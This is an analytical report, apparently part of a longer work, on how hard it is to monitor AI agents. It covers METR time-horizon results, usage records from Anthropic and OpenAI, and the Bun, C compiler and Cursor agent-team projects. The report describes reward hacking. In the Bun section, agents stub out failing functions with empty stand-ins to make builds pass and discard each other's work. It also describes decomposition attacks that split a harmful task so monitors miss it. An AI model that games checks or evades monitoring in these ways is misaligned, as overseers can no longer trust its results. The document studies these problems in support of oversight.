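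In November 2026, METR published a broader set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The fast trend therefore seems to have continued past the limit of the earlier tests.

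### The price of reliability

Few owners would let an agent run their shop if it succeeded only half the time. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

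In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% reliability is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other.

A quick calculation supports METR's caution. The 50% and 80% points determine a logistic curve, so anyone can extend it to 99%. This gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and about ten minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That almost ninetyfold difference is surely too large to be real improvement over half a year. It probably arises because a curve fitted to successes and failures in the middle of the range is a very poor guide to the far end, where a firm that can't tolerate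 mistakes would have to operate.

### Why small errors matter in long runs

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The reason is that the chance of making an error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability p, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

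| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time on each step usually passes a ten-step test but fails most hundred-step jobs. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it run ten times as long at the same risk. The kitchenware shop's agents take 50,400 actions a week, so to have an even chance of an error-free week, they would need to average no more than one error in about 73,000 actions.

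This is too pessimistic as a forecast because it treats every error as final. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors effectively moves down one row in the table. A monitor that catches the errors in time has the same effect, which is a good reason to check during a run and not just at the end.

The formula also fits METR's results imperfectly. If errors struck at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times. A possible reason is that some tasks are hard for a model however short they are, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of the same length. If so, monitoring would be easier than if errors were spread evenly through a run, because a firm that knows which jobs its agents get wrong can concentrate its reviewers on those jobs.

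Running longer doesn't guarantee more results, either, and can leave a lot to review for little improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, a figure METR calls very uncertain. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed it was random noise.

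### One agent or a team

A team of agents can be more or less reliable than a single agent, depending on the work and how the agents share it. Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. If each does one part of a job and every part must be right, the team succeeds 59% of the time. If all five attempt the same problem and someone can recognise a correct answer, the team fails only when all five are wrong, or once in 100,000 attempts.

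Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most systematic comparison so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, one of which was a single agent. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same throughout, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation. They tested 260 combinations across six sets of tasks.

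| Type of task | Best team against a single agent | Worst team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with a centralised team, and in planning it fell from 57% to 17% with independent agents.

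The run records show why the results differed. A single agent can build a wall in Minecraft in three turns, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Two of the three had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the budget. In financial analysis, a single agent searched one source after another and covered too little, whereas a team could follow several lines of research at once.

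Adding agents also tended to lower scores once a single agent scored above about 45%, because there was little left to gain and coordination still used part of the same budget. On this evidence, better models should make teams less attractive. But the newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination. Equal budgets also isolate the effect of teamwork but are not well suited to predicting what firms will do, since many firms use teams to apply more computing to a job and finish it sooner. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the results explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

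In their best-known result, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The ranking is still informative because the orchestrator in a centralised team acts as a monitor, reviewing the subagents' work before combining it, and teams with that check contained their errors better.

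However, this check adds work. Kim and colleagues report coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, of 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. An owner who adds an orchestrator to catch mistakes therefore also adds much more activity that somebody else may want to monitor.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of the team instead. In its tests on building web applications, tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. The estimate of one and a half readers per agent assumed that each agent produces the same amount of text however many colleagues it has. Past eight agents, that assumption may be too optimistic. But tokens are an imperfect guide to reading time, because many of them may be text that agents reread.

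### A simulated year in business

Early office simulations gave agents separate tasks. In one by Xu and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, agents completed 30% of the tasks on their own. In newer simulations, agents run a whole business, so an early decision can cause trouble months later.

The standard example is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2. One agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and the published score is the average of five runs, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. The agent chooses products, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers by email and keeps the machine stocked. Andon Labs used lessons from real deployments to add more problems than the first version had, including suppliers who try to cheat.

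*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, describes a test in which the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal, deliveries arrive late, customers want refunds, and the agent can't reverse a payment. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The agent's context holds only about 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of what it writes, so it has to rely on notes and reminders that it wrote before knowing what would matter. A monitor faces much the same problem when the joint record doesn't fit in its context window.

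Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. When the benchmark came out in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the leading models were still far below that amount. Models had become better at staying coherent over the year, and their typical weakness was now that they didn't do the analysis a good strategy needs.

Mistakes compound differently here because most of them cost the shop some money without ending the business. An agent that gets 99% of its messages right makes 30 to 60 mistakes in the year and can still turn a profit, but a single large payment to a dishonest supplier might bankrupt it. A score based on the final bank balance combines both kinds of mistake. It also can't distinguish an agent that bargained well from one that kept money it owed to customers, so someone would have to read the messages to tell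 which happened.

### How far the results carry over

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length METR's own list of important differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require the agent to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake severely. The kitchenware shop differs on all four counts. Witkin is right that a horizon measured on isolated tasks can't be carried over to a team with a bank account, but he goes too far in concluding that the chart shows almost nothing of substance, since the same tasks clearly separate weak models from strong ones.

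Even within AI research, agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of a working week should finish most tasks of either length. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

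Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a researcher's two-hour job could take a newcomer days. If experts are ten times faster, a factor of three or four remains, which the messiness of real work could easily explain.

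The new tests from November suggest the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks need judgement and have no answer key, which is often also the case when a monitor has to decide whether an agent's conduct was acceptable.

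A firm can leave an agent alone for a week even if the agent's horizon on real work is short and it will probably fail the job. The horizon also doesn't measure what the agent might do during the run. Misconduct can even count as success, because an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Evaluating one model takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because of technical faults. Each evaluation covers about a thousand runs on tasks that METR chose and understands.

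## Usage records from deployed agents

METR chose the tasks for its thousand runs, but companies that sell or use agents have records of millions of runs on work people wanted done. These records can replace some of the guesses in the arithmetic on 30,000 agents, such as how often an agent acts and how many of its actions are irreversible. But almost all the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the agents, count their activity and decide what to release.

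### How long agents run before they stop

The turn lengths given earlier for Claude Code come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. The study uses Claude Code sessions, which are nearly all programming, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Claude classified the records by, for example, how complex the task was and whether a person was involved, and Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could.

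Turn lengths are timed, so they need no such judgement. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed, so nearly all the growth was in the longest 1% of turns. These turns are rare but matter to a monitor, because one 45-minute turn runs as long as about sixty median turns.

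The length of the longest turns rose smoothly. If better models alone had caused the rise, the length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released one. Anthropic thinks that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved. From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length was already falling when Anthropic published the data, whereas extending the earlier three-month doubling would have predicted three-hour turns by July.

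Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The comparison is weak support, since an agent that takes 42 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours is already using its full horizon. The smooth rise in turn length is better evidence, and so are records of Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. If the overhang is real, the load on monitors could grow a lot without any new model, because people could give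 existing models more autonomy.

### How people supervise longer runs

By default, users approve each action Claude Code takes. They can switch to full automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

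Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input however closely anyone watches. The records aren't enough to settle this because they show when users interrupted but not how closely they watched, so a user who never interrupted may have watched every step or none.

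People seem to interrupt agents mostly to manage the task. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped unwanted behaviour, but catching it isn't listed separately among the common reasons.

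Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval before acting. This makes supervision easier when the agent knows that it is unsure, but doesn't help when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

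On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who approve fewer steps anyway. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. However, a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

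People at OpenAI also still intervene during long tasks. In its September 2026 account of how agents affect its research, OpenAI says that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain. Nearly half of these successful tasks had no intervention, and a firm that monitored its agents only through interventions would have little idea what happened during them.

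### How much harm the actions could do

Claude also rated the API calls for risk, from 1 for actions with no consequences if they go wrong to 10 for those that could cause substantial harm. The great majority scored low. The riskier groups of similar actions included retrieving patients' medical records, which averaged 4.4, and planting hidden code that steals access keys, which averaged 6.0. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests, but it can't tell tests from real activity. Its method also drops groups with too few calls or customers, so a single very unusual deployment would not show up.

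Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 0.8% of actions as irreversible. The worked example with 30,000 agents assumed 0.1%. At 0.8%, reading and approving every irreversible action would take 360 people instead of 45, which a large company could still afford. But nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before it does damage. The share of irreversible actions may well be larger for agents in shops or hospitals.

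### Requests that Anthropic can't join up

These API figures all describe single tool calls because of how the API works. A customer's software sends the model a request containing instructions and the conversation so far. If the model responds with a tool call, the customer's software runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request. Anthropic can therefore examine one call together with its context, but it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same agent's session, let alone which agents belong to the same team.

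The kitchenware shop's five agents make 50,400 tool calls in a week. Five thousand agents that each worked for ten minutes would make about the same number, and Anthropic could not distinguish the two cases using the calls alone. But they are very different to monitor, because a mistake in the shop can have effects all week, whereas each of the other runs ends after ten minutes.

The API records can't show how long agents run, how many actions a run takes or how large teams are. The findings about run length all come from Claude Code, and they may not hold for agents that sell products.

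Sampling single calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Suppose a hundred shops each run an agent that makes ten calls with a person watching, and one trader runs an agent that makes a thousand calls alone. A person watches 99% of these deployments but only half of the calls. The share of calls is the better measure of how much activity goes unwatched, but it is a poor guide to how a typical firm uses agents.

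The gap affects safety as well as research. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and it is much harder to recognise if the provider can't link them. Anthropic calls for industry-wide work on linking requests while preserving privacy. Having customers label each run would help link honest customers' requests, but an attacker could omit the label or use a new one every time.

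The provider lacks a full record of the activity, but the customer can supply one. The customer's software sent the requests, so the customer can log which agent made each one and pass the whole record to a monitor. This evidence therefore doesn't support the strong version of the claim, that no monitor can judge the activity as a whole.

### Agents now run for more hours than people work

Records from inside the two companies are more complete because each company can count its own agents. OpenAI measures its agents' total work in agent-workdays and compares it with the working days of its research organisation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours worked by Anthropic's agents with those worked by its employees. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also published a count of the agents working on its most-used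 internal platform for research and engineering.

| Where | When in 2026 | Agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research organisation | Before June | Less than one agent-workday per human workday |
| OpenAI, research organisation | Mid-August | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Anthropic, all agents | March | Agents' hours exceed employees' hours for the first time |
| Anthropic, interactive agents only | August | Six agent hours per employee hour |
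| Anthropic, one internal platform | August | About 30,000 agents at any one time |

OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time, or roughly one agent per researcher working around the clock. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Because usage is so uneven, monitoring the heaviest users would probably cover a large part of the activity.

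More researchers are also running four or more agents at once. This count uses each day's peak and includes subagents, so a researcher whose only agent briefly launches three subagents would qualify. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, and its figures cover most but not all of the group's agent use.

The Anthropic figure of six to one counts only interactive agents, which employees direct, so adding autonomous agents would raise it. It is hard to say whether Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI, because one ratio covers a whole company and the other a research organisation.

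The worked example takes its count of 30,000 agents from a usage record. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each made a decision about every 80 seconds, whereas the rate in the example was one every 20 seconds. At the slower pace, reading every decision for ten seconds would take about 11,000 people instead of 45,000. That is still far too many, but it is one reader for every 2.7 agents rather than 1.5 readers per agent. The true pace may be faster, since "more than a billion" is a minimum.

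In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai describes figures from the company's filing for its share listing. The value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, passed its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Companies risk legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings, so this figure is probably more trustworthy than one in a blog post. But it covers every internal use of Claude, including work such as producing training data, and a switch to more expensive models would raise it even if the agents did no more work.

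### What running time leaves out

Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total of agent-workdays as one that solves an important problem, even though three agent-workdays may sound like three extra researchers. The agent hours in the study by Wilmers and colleagues are time spent on computing and using tools, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), so they don't establish how much useful work the agents did.

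Results have grown much more slowly than activity. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Usage rose 250-fold, which suggests that a monitor must now examine far more activity for each useful result. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and agents are only one influence on the pace of research.

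Reported agent hours also depend heavily on whether a company counts waiting time. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. A company that counted the whole time a session was open would report about five times as many agent hours as one that counted only computing and tool use. Waiting also limits how much the agents do. Without it, the same sessions could produce up to five times as much activity in a day, without more agents or faster models.

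People are already short of time to read what agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, that people can't read everything, since doing so would leave them only half the week for other work. The estimate also understates the monitoring load, because it covers interactive sessions but not autonomous agents.

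Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by watching over chains of agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, incorrectly says employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. The share of sessions doesn't measure working time, since one session may take a minute of somebody's attention and another an afternoon.

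The Guardian's article also quotes outside researchers who question the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company that sells agents benefits if investors believe that agents do most of its work. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four named authors are economists at Anthropic, and the others work at MIT and the software company Atlassian. But all four relied on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. I expect a financial motive to distort claims about productivity more than the estimate of reading time, which does little to promote the company.

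### How much of the work agents lead

Hours are also a poor measure of who is in charge of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that to reach AL5, the AI would have to find a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, all by itself.

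Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the long series of judgements behind the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from the work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that letting AI rate work by AI is risky and that laboratories have no standard method. Another company could sort similar work into different categories and get quite a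 different percentage.

The jump from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly the work changed. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4 ("leads"), so more than 64% was at AL3, one level below. With that much work just below the AL4 threshold, a modest change in how closely people direct their agents can move a large part of it to AL4. The next edition could show another jump for the same reason.

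For monitoring, the step from AL3 to AL4 matters more than the exact percentage. Someone who directs an agent closely sees much of what it does in the process, while someone who gives a general instruction and supervises has to set aside time to check.

METR's review is the closest thing to an outside check. It found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. This is consistent with the absence of AL5 work. It is harder to reconcile with Claude leading a quarter of all the work, although a researcher could reasonably describe an AL4 agent as an assistant. The public can't check much further because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown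 Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers were also asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. That saves time, but fewer people may hear about a problem while it is still small.

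### Agents outside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI employ people who build agents for a living and pay less than list price for computing, so other firms may never use agents in the same way. The employment study cautions that much of the economy can't copy Anthropic's practices.

Surveys reach a wider range of firms but measure activity poorly. For Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, the company and its partner Material asked more than 500 technical leaders, at firms from start-ups to large enterprises, about their use of agents in late 2025. About 57% had agents doing work beyond chat and single-step automation. Anthropic sells such agents, and technical leaders may be keener on them than their colleagues. The percentage also counts firms, not agents, so a shop with one agent that handles three-step refunds counts as much as a company with 30,000 agents.

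Public code gives a rough check that doesn't rely on what people report. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, according to The Next Web, but by the same article's weekly counts it makes less than 1% of all commits there. Both figures can be right if only about 58 million of the weekly commits are public. A reader who saw only one of them could misjudge Claude Code's share of the world's new code by a factor of nearly five.

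Coding agents are also spreading to more projects. Anthropic reports in a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, though an agent may run for much more or much less time than its user spends with it.

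AI use can grow without much change in average autonomy. PPC Land reports that the average autonomy of AI in a broad sample of Claude use barely changed, going from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026 on a scale from 1 to 5. In nearly the same months, Claude Code's longest turns doubled in length and then became somewhat shorter. These findings are compatible because a change in one turn out of a hundred barely moves an average over millions of ordinary tasks. A firm that wants to know whether its monitoring is still adequate should therefore look at its longest runs.

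Firms can do this with their own records. Claude Code can export logs in OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording what software does, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines such logs with data from GitHub. It defines a turn as the series of interactions between one human input and the next, and groups turns into sessions to compare the supervision an agent received with the code it produced. The method works only if the firm running the agents cooperates, and it covers only the tools whose logs the firm collects. If a programmer starts a second agent from another company, that agent's work may reach GitHub with no record of how long the agent ran or whether anyone was watching.

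## Agent teams on long projects and in charge of businesses

Usage records show how long agents run, but they rarely show what a team of agents did in that time. A few developers have described individual projects in detail, including how they divided the work, what went wrong and how much of the agents' work they read themselves. Three software projects from the first half of 2026 are unusually well documented.

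| Project | Agents at the peak | Time | Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, moved from Zig to Rust | 64 | 11 days | about 1 million lines added | about $165,000 |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines | just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's web browser | about 2,000 | about a week | over 1 million lines | trillions of tokens |

### Porting Bun

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its 535,496 lines of code were written in a language called Zig, and it kept having memory bugs of a kind that the compiler for another language, Rust, mostly rejects. In May 2026, Bun's creator had a team of Claude agents translate all of the code into Rust. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

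He first spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents turned the results into written guides, and he tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The rest of the work ran in about 50 workflows. In each one, a loop gave an agent a file, a compiler error or a failing test, two other agents reviewed its change, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Half of the 64 agents that worked through some 16,000 compiler errors were reviewers.

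Two minutes into the full run, the agents started to wreck each other's work. They shared a folder, and one agent set aside the unsaved changes in it, another brought changes back, and then a command threw changes away. Each of these commands is safe for a programmer working alone, but the combination caused harm that a reviewer looking at one change at a time could not have noticed. Sumner noticed it and changed the workflow to forbid the commands.

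Later Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, and the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In both cases he corrected the process and left the individual changes to the agents, which is much less work when there are thousands of changes.

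The main check on the result was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

He spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and looking for problems. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the old, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. Even so, he can only have seen a small part of the activity. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take 3,800 hours to read even at the skimming pace assumed for the fleet of 30,000 agents. Someone reading at that pace for twelve hours a day would have covered about 3% in that time.

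A machine could have read everything, but it would have cost more than the 1% of the agents' reading cost suggested by the worked example. The agents read 5.9 billion fresh tokens and 72 billion cached ones. A monitor that read all the fresh and newly written text once would read 6.6 billion tokens, at a cost of about $66,000, or 40% of the project's cost. (This assumes $10 per million fresh tokens, which fits Sumner's total if cached tokens cost a tenth as much and written ones five times as much.) The saving is smaller than in the worked example, presumably because Bun's agents worked in many short runs and so reread less of their own context. The $66,000 is an upper limit because many agents read the same files, and a model at a tenth of the price would reduce it to 4% of the project's cost.

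The new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), which the team has since repaired. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Rust check that resembles Zig's is left out of the released version, along with any useful work written inside it, so the program ran correctly in development but not after release. Reviewers who compare the old code with the new are likely to miss this kind of error.

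Sumner also reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, looked inside his own copy and found a Bun version number that fits the claim.

### A compiler without a manager

Anthropic's C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run, shows how far a team of agents can get with almost no organisation. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. Each worked in its own container, a sealed environment with a copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file to a shared folder. It then did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file, and a script started a fresh agent. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick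 another.

Most agents simply took the next obvious problem. A few had standing jobs, such as removing duplicated code, improving speed or criticising the design.

Carlini didn't supervise the agents as they worked. He put most of his effort into the tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. As long as there were hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

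His solution used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the part the agents' compiler had built, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could work on a different bug, and nobody had to read the code to find out whether it worked.

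The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But on ordinary PC processors it relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux, because the agents couldn't make their own code small enough. Near the end, new features also kept breaking old ones. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

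The code is public, so other people can check it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, published a review of it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed.

### Cursor's two thousand agents

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, used much larger teams to build a web browser. Its first attempt resembled Carlini's, except that the agents claimed tasks in one shared file, which each agent had to lock while editing. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. With nobody in charge, they also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

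The final design was a tree of agents. A root planner divided the goal into tasks and could start subplanners for parts of it. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code and sent a written handoff to the planner that had created the task. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that workers had no information about the larger system, and that the root planner had none about which agents were doing its tasks, or whether any were. The root planner's view of the project therefore came from the shared code and from what the agents below it included in their reports.

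The agent team made ten million tool calls in a week. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 28,000 hours, or a week's work for nearly 700 people. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that nobody intervened once the system had started, and that an operator could stop a run but not steer it.

Cursor had originally put an integrator agent in charge of quality and of merging the other agents' work. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so the company removed it. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, since a single typo could halt the whole team while many agents tried to fix it. Lin says the error rate then stayed low and steady.

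This is a real case of central monitoring by a machine becoming impractical. The monitor failed because it was slow, and there is no sign that it couldn't judge the work. Bun's team avoided the queue by giving every implementer its own two reviewers, so reviewing capacity grew with the team. But this meant that no reviewer saw how the changes fitted together.

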